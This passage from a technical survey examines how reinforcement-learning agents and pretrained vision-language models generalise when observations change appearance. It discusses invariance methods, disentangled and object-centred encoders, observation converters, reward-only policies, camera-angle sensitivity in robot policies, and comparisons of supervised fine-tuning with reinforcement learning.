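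Lyle states that in the linear case the domains are enough, roughly speaking, if every variable has at least one domain that intervenes on it, or if the domains change all the variables at once in a particular way. Lyle also assumes that each variable has its own independent source of randomness. If a single coin flip set both the position of the key and the colour of the light, the method could not rely on its usual tests to separate them.

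Domains that are too similar cause a related problem. In the capped regression game, if the best weight on a spurious feature is 0.9 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, the feature ends up with a weight of 0.8. Comparing the domains therefore hardly reduces the policy's reliance on it.

The number of domains also matters. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the original guarantee for IRM requires the number of domains to grow in proportion to the number of features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a converse for linear models in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. If there are no more training domains than spurious features, IRM can prefer a predictor that relies on those features, and an image can contain many of them.

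These results don't contradict Lyle's claim that two or three domains can be enough. A single domain can intervene on several variables at once, and Lyle's setting includes a list of variables to test, which a network that works from pixels doesn't have.

Most of these methods also need domain labels. A simulator can supply them without extra work, but a robot's records may not show when the lighting changed. Poor labels can make the comparison useless. If a designer randomly splits pooled data into two "domains", every spurious feature is equally useful in both, apart from chance differences, and so looks invariant.

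### Does comparing domains beat pooling them?

In supervised learning, pooled training has been hard to beat. Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning to Generalize* that it can outperform many methods designed to generalise to new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who helped propose IRM, later compared many such methods on image-classification benchmarks in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. When they tuned every method with equal care, none clearly beat pooled training. Lyle likewise says that IRM needs extensive tuning and often fails to capture the invariances that motivated it.

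Tuning is particularly difficult here because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. A designer who tunes on the training domains may choose settings that favour spurious features, since these raise training performance. One alternative is to hold out a training domain and tune on that domain instead.

Li and colleagues build this rehearsal into the training itself. At each step, they divide the training domains into two groups, with losses F and G, and minimise

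F(θ) + βG(θ − αF′(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, F′ is the gradient of F, and α and β are constants. The second term measures how well the network would do on the held-back group after a training step on the other. For small steps, this is close to minimising both losses while favouring weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions. An improvement that helps only one group counts for less. The method applies to reinforcement learning as well as classification, and it needs domain labels but no separate encoder.

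Defenders of invariance can argue that the results depend on the benchmark. Pooled training fails badly when a spurious feature predicts the answer better than the real cause does. On the coloured digits, it scored 10.5%, while the best invariance methods scored about 60%. The spurious features in ordinary photograph collections may be weaker. But even on the digits, pooled training reached 71.4% when the images were greyscale. If a designer already knows which feature is spurious, removing it works better than training a network to discover it.

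In reinforcement learning, designers can also create training domains on purpose. Sonar and colleagues suggest combining IPO with domain randomisation, which could generate rooms with many key colours. Augmentation goes further by producing two versions of the same observation. The designer knows that both come from the same latent state, so the network doesn't have to work out which states correspond.

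It is less clear how much explicit comparison adds once such variety is available. In the CoinRun test by Lee and colleagues, nearly all of the improvement came from the distorted images rather than from also requiring the features to match. More recent methods, such as VIGOR (2026), combine the two ideas. The 2026 KAGE-Bench comparison by Cherepanov and colleagues did not include IPO, invariant causal prediction or domain-adversarial training.

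## Can a new observation be translated into a form the policy already knows?

A designer can put a converter between the world and the policy, so that a grey key reaches the policy as a red one, instead of training the policy to ignore colour. Converters have worked in a range of experiments, but many need extra information about the new domain, such as sample pictures, a written description or practice runs. Those that need practice runs are not zero-shot.

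Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, define what an exact converter has to do. If latent state s produces observation φ_old(s) in the old domain and φ_new(s) in the new one, the converter U must satisfy

φ_old(s) = U(φ_new(s)) for every s.

A policy that acts on U(o) then earns the same return in the new domain as it did in the old one. Such a U exists only if the new observation contains everything the old one did. A simple converter can turn colour pictures into greyscale, but it can't recover the colours of two keys that look the same in grey. Even when an exact converter exists, as it does for the swapped keys, the agent needs a way to identify it.

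| What does the converting | What it needs from the new domain | Is the test zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with separate factors | Nothing, or unlabelled pictures | Yes, unless the encoder trained on pictures from the test domain |
| Object-centred encoder | Nothing | Yes |
| Language model and picture generator | A caption for every observation, and a description of the new task | Yes, but with extra information |
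| Learned inverse mapping | Thousands of steps of practice, without reward | No |
| Policy that receives only rewards and actions | A reward at every step | Yes, if the reward is available |
| Network that ignores the order of its inputs | Nothing | Yes, for reordered inputs |

### Separate features for separate factors

An encoder can translate new observations for the policy if it stores each aspect of the scene in its own feature. For example, if colour is in one feature and position in another, the policy can learn to use position alone. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

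Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, train the encoder first, freeze it, and only then train the policy. The encoder compresses each picture o into a short list of features z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training maximises

E[log p(o|z)] − β KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture. The second penalises the amount of information in the features, and grows as the encoder's distribution over features, q(z|o), moves away from p(z), which is random noise with every feature independent. Setting β above 1 strengthens this penalty, and the encoder then tends to represent separate factors with separate features.

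In one test, the agent played a three-dimensional game in which it had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. During policy training, cans and hats appeared only in a green room, but in the test they appeared in a pink one. These combinations were new only to the policy, because the encoder's training pictures had shown every object in both rooms. A test with a simulated robot arm was stricter because it used object colours that were absent from both the encoder's and the policy's training, and mostly new camera positions.

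Higgins and colleagues report a median 2.7-fold improvement over ordinary agents. A version with a less disentangled encoder did significantly worse after training on the same pictures, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the gain. However, at the β needed to separate the factors in the three-dimensional game, the information penalty made the rebuilt pictures lose the objects. Higgins and colleagues solved this by training the decoder to match another network's features instead of the raw pixels.

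Xing, Nagata and colleagues describe a later method, LUSR, in *Domain Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (2021). An encoder trained on unlabelled pictures from several domains splits the features into a part that all domains share, such as the shape of a road, and a part specific to each domain, such as the background colour. The policy then trains in one domain on only the shared features, whereas the invariance methods train one policy across labelled domains.

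Xing and colleagues tested LUSR in a racing game and a driving simulator. The policy had not been trained in any of the test domains, but the encoder had already seen pictures from some of them, so the test was fully zero-shot only in the others. They report that the policy transferred to similar domains without losing performance. *Unified State Representation Learning under Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a follow-up that keeps training the encoder on altered pictures while the policy learns.

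### Replacing unfamiliar values with remembered ones

Even with the factors separated, the action rule may respond badly if a grey key gives the colour feature a value that never occurred in training. ALDA, a method from *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (Batra and Sukhatme, 2024), replaces that value with one it has stored.

The encoder produces 12 features, and each feature has its own list of 12 stored values. If f is the encoder's output for one feature and v₁ to v₁₂ are the stored values, ALDA passes on

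z = Σ_k w_k v_k, where w_k is proportional to exp(−β|f − v_k|).

This β, a different constant from DARLA's, controls how strongly the nearest stored value dominates. It is 100 in the main experiments. The stored values start out evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and change during training. With the starting values, an output of 0.30 becomes 0.27, the nearest value on the list. If a grey key pushes the colour feature to 1.8, ALDA passes on 1. The other 11 features stay the same if the encoder has kept colour out of them.

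Choosing the single nearest value may not be essential. Batra and Sukhatme found that much smaller values of β, down to 1, had little effect on generalisation in a walking task. In the formula, the weights stop changing once f exceeds every stored value, which may explain this result. With β = 1 and the starting values, for example, the output is about 0.37 whether f is 1.8 or 5. The benefit may therefore come largely from limiting how much an unfamiliar picture can change each feature.

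A comparison with another disentangling encoder, which had no stored values, suggests that these values matter. Agents using that encoder did well in the new domains early in training and then slowly got worse, while agents with stored values did not decline. The two encoders also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

### How ALDA compares with augmentation

Batra and Sukhatme trained agents on four simulated control tasks with unaltered images, using five seeds. They then tested the agents in two settings, one with extreme new colours and the other with a video background and a shaking camera. ALDA did better than DARLA and two other methods that don't use augmentation. SVEA, the augmentation method of Hansen and colleagues, did better overall, although ALDA equalled it in some cases. Every method did much worse with the video background and shaking camera, where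 ALDA matched SVEA on two of the four tasks.

Batra and Sukhatme argue that SVEA had an unfair advantage because it blended photographs from a very large collection into its training pictures, which probably made the test pictures more familiar. When they replaced the photographs with mild colour changes, SVEA did worse than ALDA with extreme colours and matched it with the video and moving camera.

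Mild recolouring is an easy test, however. In the earlier tests by Hansen and colleagues, when only the colours changed, SVEA did as well with random convolutions, which need no outside pictures, as it did with photographs. Batra and Sukhatme would object that convolutions also make the training pictures more like the test pictures. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how a method copes with something completely unexpected, but a designer who only wants a robot to work under new lighting has little reason to avoid augmentation.

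They also claim to prove that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. Under their theorem, if irrelevant factors don't affect estimates of future reward, no single feature can mix a relevant factor with an irrelevant one. The proof assumes that changing a mixed feature must change the estimates, but later layers can cancel the change. Suppose one feature is position plus colour and another is colour alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives position, so the estimates can ignore colour even though the first feature mixes the two. Augmentation can therefore protect a policy from irrelevant factors without separating them from relevant ones in its encoder.

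ALDA can also fail when colour matters, because the nearest stored value may be wrong. If the encoder maps purple and yellow to the same stored colour, a policy that has to match keys to doors can't tell a purple key from a yellow one. The designer also has to choose the number of features. Batra and Sukhatme based their choice of 12 on the number of state variables in the tasks, and using more made the results worse.

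*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA to robots that learn by imitation and reports similar gains. The researchers chose imitation because reinforcement learning from images needs too much practice on a real robot.

### Encoders that divide the picture into objects

Object-centred encoders divide a picture into slots, each of which should describe one object, so recolouring an object should change only that object's slot. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* tests this idea by pre-training encoders on unlabelled pictures and then using their output as the input to PPO agents.

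Success rates stayed fairly stable when the target was always a blue square and only the other objects changed colour. Ordinary networks were also fairly stable, so the slots weren't the reason. The harder task was to find the odd one out, the object whose colour or shape matched no other object in the scene. This rule works for any set of colours that the agent can tell apart, but unfamiliar colours still sharply reduced the success of every agent that had learned the task.

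The researchers then tested whether the encoder or the policy was the problem. One encoder, SLATE, had trained on pictures with blue, green, yellow and red objects, but the policy had trained only on blue and green ones. They tested the agent on blue and yellow objects, then on red and yellow ones. For comparison, they also tested it on pink and cyan objects, whose colours were new to both the encoder and the policy. They ran a similar pair of tests with shapes.

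| What had not met the new property | Success with new colours | Success with new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| The policy only | 56.7% | 66.3% |
| The encoder and the policy | 59.0% | 52.7% |

With familiar colours and shapes, the agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. Showing the encoder the test colours in advance recovered none of the loss. This suggests that most of the trouble with colours arose in the policy, which had never learned to compare slots with those colours. Showing the encoder the test shapes in advance may have helped, but the difference of 13.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, with three seeds per result.

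Even agents that received an exact list of every object's position, size, colour and shape instead of a picture generalised poorly to new shapes. When two new shapes replaced the old ones, these agents' success at finding the odd one out by colour or shape fell from 94.3% to 15.3%, while that of the SLATE agents fell from 92.7% to 52.7%. The list gave each shape as an integer, so a new shape was an unfamiliar number, much like grey in MiniGrid. A slot encoder can give similar shapes similar features.

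*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025) studies this question with robot arms. It tests unseen colours on distracting objects separately from unseen background colours. The distinction matters because a new background can change every part of the image that the encoder has to divide into objects.

### Using language to match new objects to old ones

An encoder has no way of knowing that a toy duck should play the part of a blue box. In *ASPECT*, a language model makes that match:

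1. A captioning module describes the current picture, for example as a yellow duck 1.0 units away and 34.3 degrees to the left.
2. The language model receives this caption, a description of the environment, and the old and new tasks. It rewrites the caption to fit the old task, so the duck becomes a blue box in the same place.
3. An encoder extracts the layout of the real picture. A decoder then draws an imagined picture from that layout and the rewritten caption.
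4. The old policy chooses an action from the imagined picture.

The language model never chooses an action, unlike a general-purpose vision-language agent. The encoder and decoder train only on captioned pictures from the old domain. The encoder learns to leave out information that a separate network could use to predict the caption, much as the domain-adversarial encoder leaves out the background. The decoder therefore has to get the object types from the caption.

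The table gives the average number of correct pickups in ten attempts, over five seeds. MiniWorld is the three-dimensional companion to MiniGrid. Brief retraining means 50,000 steps in the new MiniGrid tasks and 20,000 in the MiniWorld ones.

| Test | Old policy alone | With translation | Brief retraining | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new target | 0.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| MiniWorld, new target | 2.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
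| MiniWorld, new target, walls and floor | 3.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| MiniGrid, old target now a distractor | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| MiniWorld, old target now a distractor | 2.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Some tests turn the old target into a distractor. In MiniWorld, an agent that had learned to pick up blue boxes had to leave them alone and pick up a duck. The old policy on its own picked up the blue box 8.2 times out of ten. With translation, the agent picked it up only 0.2 times out of ten, because the language model used the new task description to rewrite the box as a green ball, which the policy had learned to avoid. No policy could tell from the picture alone that the box had changed roles. The written task supplies that information, so this is partly a test of following a new goal.

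The captions provide even more information, because in the main experiments the software fills in a template with each object's type and location, taken directly from the simulator. The system therefore never has to recognise an unfamiliar object or judge where it is. When the task is to walk to one object and avoid another, the caption contains nearly everything the agent needs. A short program could read the caption and steer towards the named target, and comparing the system with such a program would show how much the imagined pictures add.

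The researchers also tried captions from a vision-language model, and the MiniWorld scores stayed between 8.4 and 8.6. But they gave that model the true object types, distances and angles too, and regenerated or corrected captions that contained mistakes. The results show that the method tolerates varied wording, but they don't show that it can recognise new objects from pixels.

The decoder is a further source of error. It produces distorted pictures when an object is very close to the camera, and it sometimes leaves out the object that the caption asks for. The paper proves that the loss in value is at most

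2LQε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in any imagined state, L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the state, and Q is the largest possible size of a future reward. With L = Q = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this permits a loss of 2, the whole range of possible values. The bound is therefore no reassurance unless the imagined pictures are almost perfect everywhere.

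### Learning to reverse the mapping

Mahajan and colleagues learn the converter from experience in the new domain. Their algorithm, LUMOS, relies on the same actions having the same effects in both domains. It runs a sequence of actions chosen in advance many times in each domain, then adjusts the converter until the average converted observation at each step matches the average in the old domain. In some experiments it also matches the spread.

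Suppose the new domain rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees. One action sequence gives an average velocity of (1, 0) in the old coordinates and (0.71, 0.71) in the new ones. A linear converter for two numbers has four weights, and this comparison gives only two equations. A second sequence, with averages of (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71), supplies the other two. The converter is then

x_old = 0.71(x + y), y_old = 0.71(y − x).

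The sequences have to move the observations in enough different directions. For linear converters, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most proportional to √(Hd/(nλ)), apart from logarithmic terms, where H is the episode length, d is the number of features in the new domain, and n is the number of runs in that domain. λ measures how much the average features vary in the direction that the actions explore least. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound, but if λ is close to zero, the bound is too large to be useful.

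The algorithm needs experience in the new domain, but no reward from it. The table shows the largest number of steps in each kind of test, calculated from the published settings as sequences × length × repetitions.

| What changes | Steps in the new domain, at most |
|---|---|
| Coordinates rotated by 45°, or ten readings for each sensor value | 14,400 to 48,600 |
| Pixels instead of sensor readings (CartPole) | 50,000 |
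| Colour instead of greyscale (two Atari-style games) | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Some readings in polar coordinates | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Pixels instead of a map of objects (*Breakout*) | 200,000 |

With these budgets, the converted policies often came close to their performance in the old domain and consistently beat agents that learned the new domain from scratch with the same amount of practice. They also beat agents that started from the old policy and retrained with reward. This is strong evidence that reversing the mapping takes less practice than learning the task again, though it doesn't show zero-shot transfer.

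The ten-sensor test shows why the converter can be so much easier to learn than the policy. Each original number becomes ten readings, each with its own scale and offset. The scales add up to 1 and the offsets to 0, so adding the ten readings gives back the original number. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn this relationship while also learning to walk.

The colour test is easier than "recoloured Atari games" might suggest. It uses MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with greyscale observations in the old domain and colour in the new one. The usual conversion from colour to greyscale is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, so a designer who knew that the old policy used greyscale could apply it directly, without any practice. A benchmark of visual changes might instead turn a red player green, which is a different problem.

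An exact converter may not exist when the sensors are unreliable. In the CartPole test with pixels, the average return after 50,000 steps was 119. It fell to 91 when each pixel had a 10% chance of going blank, and to 58 when each frame had a 10% chance of repeating the last one. A repeated frame can't show the current state, and the converter has no memory from which to infer it.

Matching averages can also miss a difference that matters. Suppose the agent in the swapped-key room always takes the left key and tries the door. In both domains, the left key is red half the time and the door opens half the time. The averages and spreads therefore match even if the converter leaves the colours unchanged. The domains differ in which key colour opens the door, but the published algorithm would not detect this because it compares each feature separately.

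### Acting on reward alone

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) train policies whose only input is the history of rewards and actions, so changes to the image can't affect them. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal on a line. If a step to the right changes the reward from −3 to −4, the goal must be to the left. In two dimensions, the agent needs more trial steps because it has to combine several distances to locate the goal.

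They tested the policies with the original colours and with a swapped palette, over 50 trials.

| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a target | 97.06 ± 1.36 | 95.96 ± 2.47 |
| Balancing a pole | 758.74 ± 62.79 | 755.45 ± 52.63 |
| Car racing | 775.37 ± 225.27 | 715.93 ± 264.28 |

The results are nearly equal because the design keeps the colours from reaching the policy. Any difference must come from chance or something else that varied between the runs. The point task's difference of 1.10 is almost three times its standard error, which is large for chance alone. The table confirms that the software works as intended, but it doesn't measure how well a policy copes with new colours.

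Reward-only policies lose performance because they ignore observations. In the original domains, they reached 95% of the performance of policies with full state information on the point task, 66% on the pole and 70% on car racing. The loss grows quickly as the state becomes more complex. In a variant of the point task, they earned 98.7% of the best possible reward with one dimension but only 57.2% with six, while policies with full state information stayed above 99% throughout.

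The reward also has to be informative at every step. In Door Key, the reward comes only at the end, so the policy's input would be a string of zeros. For this reason, Byrd and colleagues replaced the racing game's original reward with one based on the car's distance from the next waypoint and the angle between its heading and the track.

The policy also needs the reward signal during the test, and most deployed agents would not have it. The same racing policy drove a simulated robot through scans of two real buildings without retraining, but the software calculated the reward from the robot's position relative to a recorded route. A robot that can measure its position relative to a route already has much of the information its camera would otherwise provide. In terms of Song and colleagues' model, the reward acts as a part of the observation that stays the same in every domain.

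Byrd and colleagues offer two ways to avoid needing the reward at test time, though both require data from the new domain. The first is to train a network to estimate the reward from pictures. With a network trained on 100,000 samples of the pole task, a reward-only policy scored 736, compared with 836 in its original domain. A policy that relied on estimates of the full state, whose five numbers were much harder to estimate than the single reward, scored 189, no better than random actions. The second is to use the reward-only policy to train a new policy that takes pictures as input. In a three-dimensional version of the racing game, the new policy came close to the best possible performance after 70,000 steps.

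### When the inputs arrive in a different order

Some changes of mapping are regular enough that a designer can build the solution into the network. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) consider agents whose inputs arrive in a shuffled order. An ordinary network ties each of its weights to a particular input position, and even CartPole's four variables can be ordered in 24 ways.

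Their design gives each input its own copy of one small network, and all the copies share the same weights. An attention mechanism then combines their outputs. In simplified form, it calculates

m = Σ_i w_i x_i,

where x_i is the output of copy i and the weight w_i depends on the content of that output, not on its position in the list. Reordering the inputs only reorders the terms of the sum, so m stays the same. The system could still perform its task when the researchers shuffled the inputs several times during an episode.

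Shuffling requires no converter, no pictures from the new domain and no practice there, because the designer has specified in advance exactly which changes should make no difference. The network has to work out what each input means from its values instead of its position, so shuffling doesn't protect against unfamiliar values. For example, if a grey key has the unfamiliar colour number 5, moving that number to a different place in the list doesn't help the network interpret it.

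## Do large pretrained models trained with reinforcement learning still show the gap?

Large pretrained models still perform worse under some new observation mappings, although they perform well under others. "Unseen" also has a weaker meaning for these models, because the pictures and text from the web used to train them almost certainly included grey keys, red playing cards and dim rooms. A PPO network that starts from random weights, by contrast, has never received a picture of a grey key before the test. When researchers call red cards "unseen" for a pretrained model, they mean that red cards were absent from the later stage in which the model learned the card game.

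A pretrained model may have some skill with red cards before reinforcement learning on black cards begins. That training can improve the skill, leave it unchanged or damage it, so a useful test also reports the model's starting score on red cards.

### Camera position is the main weakness in 2026

Many of the newest results come from vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot data.

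*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests one such policy on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with seven kinds of change. New lighting, new backgrounds and sensor noise lowered the success rate by only 1.6, 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points. New camera positions lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

Other policies have the same weakness. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites LIBERO-Plus results in which moving the camera cut success from over 90% to below 30%. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) tested policies from camera angles absent from training, with the camera rotated around a simulated robot by up to 90° to either side. A policy built on the GR00T N1.7 model succeeded in 28.4% of attempts, and the paper's method raised this to 38.4%.

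Moving the camera can change a vision-language-action policy's actions even when the physical scene stays the same (*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026). According to *AnyCamVLA*, these policies overfit to the viewpoints in their training data because they work from 2D images without information about the camera's position.

Suppose a policy learns from an overhead camera to move the gripper to the robot's right when an object appears to the right of the gripper in the image. If someone turns the camera by 30°, the same rule sends the gripper 30° off course, so it misses by about 5 centimetres over a 10-centimetre reach. Dimmer light, by contrast, changes neither the object's position in the image nor the correct movement.

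These camera results mainly concern imitation learning. The policies in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* learned from expert demonstrations, the models that *AnyCamVLA* describes learned from recorded robot movements, and policies for LIBERO tasks usually learn from demonstrations. *PF-RL* (2026) does use reinforcement learning, and includes tests on real robots that fold clothes, stack plates, collect blocks and arrange flowers. Its visual tests change the objects, background or lighting, but not the camera position.

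### From black cards to red ones

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to reproduce example answers. Given a question x, it makes the reference answer y\* more probable by minimising −log π(y\*|x). For a robot, the reference answers are recorded movements, so SFT is a form of imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more probable.

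*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts images and text. In one task, the model saw four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number once and equalled 24. It was trained on spades and clubs, then tested on hearts and diamonds. The latent task stayed the same because the suit doesn't affect the answer, but the suit symbols changed in shape as well as colour.

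In the other task, the model followed written directions through street photographs. It trained on 1,000 routes in New York, and the test used 18 routes in nine cities.

The researchers first gave the model some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. They then continued training it with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
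|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in nine cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The street percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 routes. The gain from reinforcement learning is large, but the fall after SFT is a single route and could easily be chance. Two of the test routes were New York routes not used in training, so at least 12 of the 14 successes were in new cities. A new city also has different landmarks and street layouts, so the card test is the better test of appearance.

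The table shows how training on one appearance changed performance on another. Training on black cards alone can improve performance on red ones. The table doesn't give the generalisation gap, which also depends on each model's final score on black cards.

Part of the improvement may come from the reward. A correct equation earned 5 points, and misreading the cards carried an extra penalty of 1.5, so the reward directly encouraged accurate card reading. The model's card reading improved with reinforcement learning and got worse with SFT. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT mainly fitted the words of the reasoning, which outnumber the words that identify the cards.

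SFT also struggled with the picture version of the game before its appearance changed. In ten more SFT runs with different settings, success under the training rules never rose above 30%. The test format may also have put SFT at a disadvantage, because a model had up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback after each one, but the SFT examples contained only correct first answers. In a text version of the game, adding mistakes and feedback to the SFT examples didn't solve the problem.

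The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the model it started from. Without SFT, the model gave long, rambling answers and never improved at the text version of the game. When SFT had badly overfitted the model to one set of rules, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under a different set.

### Is imitation really the problem?

Later work disputes the idea that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the difference depends largely on the SFT data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to each question, so it usually learns from far more material than in SFT. When the researchers matched the total number of generated answers, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning. When they also mixed data sources carefully, SFT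 generalised better.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also differed in training length and in whether the example answers included long reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of supervised fine-tuning.

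Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, identified the cause of one such failure. They trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always used the action names "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used new names, such as "1" for up. The table gives success rates for a Qwen model.

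| Training method | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SFT with varied action names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| SFT with varied names and written reasoning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

To find out why ordinary SFT scored zero, the researchers built a fake version of the game in which the prompt gave the new action names but the game accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training. When each training example used four random words as action names, the model had to read the instructions and could then handle new names.

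The result weakens the case against SFT, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the written reasoning came from another model trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the test scores, which somewhat inflates all the figures. The experiment changed the names of actions but not how the grid looked, so it doesn't overturn the result with red cards. But its lesson about inputs that never vary in training does apply to pictures.

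### What reinforcement learning added on a robot arm

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of change that robot tests often mix. Visual changes alter how the scene looks, semantic changes introduce new objects or instructions, and execution changes vary the starting positions or move an object during the attempt. Only the visual tests isolate a new observation mapping.

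The task was to pick up an object in a simulator and put it on a plate. The researchers started with OpenVLA, a model pretrained on web data and robot demonstrations. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which more demonstrations stopped improving performance. They trained another with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations. Both versions trained with 16 table designs.

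The tests used five new tables or laid unfamiliar textures over the image. The textures covered either the whole image or only the object, plate and arm, and they shifted at every step. The results table gives average success rates over three seeds, with the drop from training in brackets.

| Visual change | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (training conditions) | 0.781 | 0.938 |
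| New table | 0.719 (8%) | 0.844 (10%) |
| Weak texture on objects and arm | 0.719 (8%) | 0.833 (11%) |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 0.557 (29%) | 0.630 (33%) |
| Weak texture on whole image | 0.708 (9%) | 0.854 (9%) |
| Strong texture on whole image | 0.505 (35%) | 0.667 (29%) |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher success rate in every test, but it didn't make the policy less sensitive to appearance. The average relative loss in success rate was about 18% for both methods. In percentage points, the gap was slightly larger with reinforcement learning, at 17 compared with 14, because that policy started from a higher success rate.

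Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT was much clearer when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose. SFT's success fell by 57% and reinforcement learning's by 15%. With new objects, the drops were 42% and 24%. These differences explain the 42.6% lead that the paper reports for reinforcement learning on a test with both new objects and new tables. On new tables alone, its lead was 17%, slightly less than the 20% in training.

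During trial and error, the arm moved through a wider range of positions than the demonstrations covered, and the policy learned to recover from failed grasps. But every attempt used one of the same 16 tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method made the policy more robust to visual changes than this variety of tables did.

The recovery skills may still help indirectly when the image changes. With strong textures on the objects and arm, the reinforcement-learning policy grasped the object slightly less often than the SFT policy (80% of attempts versus 84%) but completed the task more often. It was apparently better at the steps after the grasp, though no better at finding the object.

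### The same puzzle in different symbols

For a language model, a new observation mapping can be a different set of characters representing the same objects. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on Sokoban. The model received the puzzle as a grid of characters, with # for a wall, X for a box and O for a target. One test replaced the usual characters with others, such as W, G and C, but kept the same rules.

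The new symbols made no clear difference. Across seven training settings, which varied the number of actions allowed per turn, average success was 22.7% with the usual symbols and 23.9% with the new ones. In the best setting, the rates were 33.6% and 31.6%. Each test had 256 puzzles, so a single rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

This is weak evidence of invariance, because the model trained with reinforcement learning failed most of the ordinary puzzles too. It scored 20.3% on ordinary Sokoban, compared with 74.6% for SFT on worked solutions. It may have solved only puzzles that need a few lucky pushes, which would be just as easy with any set of symbols.

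The same study includes a game in which the model chooses once between two options whose names hint at their rewards. The model chose correctly every time when the names fitted their usual associations, but only 67.6% of the time when the researchers reversed those associations. This looks like the room with swapped keys. If only the association had changed, though, the two rates would have to add up to 100%, so the tests must have differed in some other way.

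Misleading names also caused trouble in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026). Researchers replaced the meaningful terms in games' written rules, then had language models use those rules to work out the state of a game several moves ahead. Performance fell only mildly overall. Ordinary dictionary words were the hardest replacements, harder than random strings, probably because their real meanings conflicted with the rules. The study tested how well models follow written rules, not how well a policy performs after learning the games through reward.

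*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) found a much greater dependence on names. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans for ten kinds of problem, and it produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems of these kinds. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the names of actions and objects with codes such as "a_0" and "o_7", even though training had introduced the codes gradually. Each problem had its own set of codes, so the model lost both the meaning of the names and the chance to reuse them across problems.

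The model produced no valid plans on two unfamiliar kinds of problem, either before or after reinforcement learning with an automatic plan checker. Those problems had new rules as well as new names, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity to appearance.

The form of the observation can also determine whether reinforcement learning works, even when the latent task is the same. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that a Llama model with eight billion parameters made no meaningful progress on Sokoban when it received the puzzle as a grid, so they had to list the coordinates of the walls, boxes and player instead.

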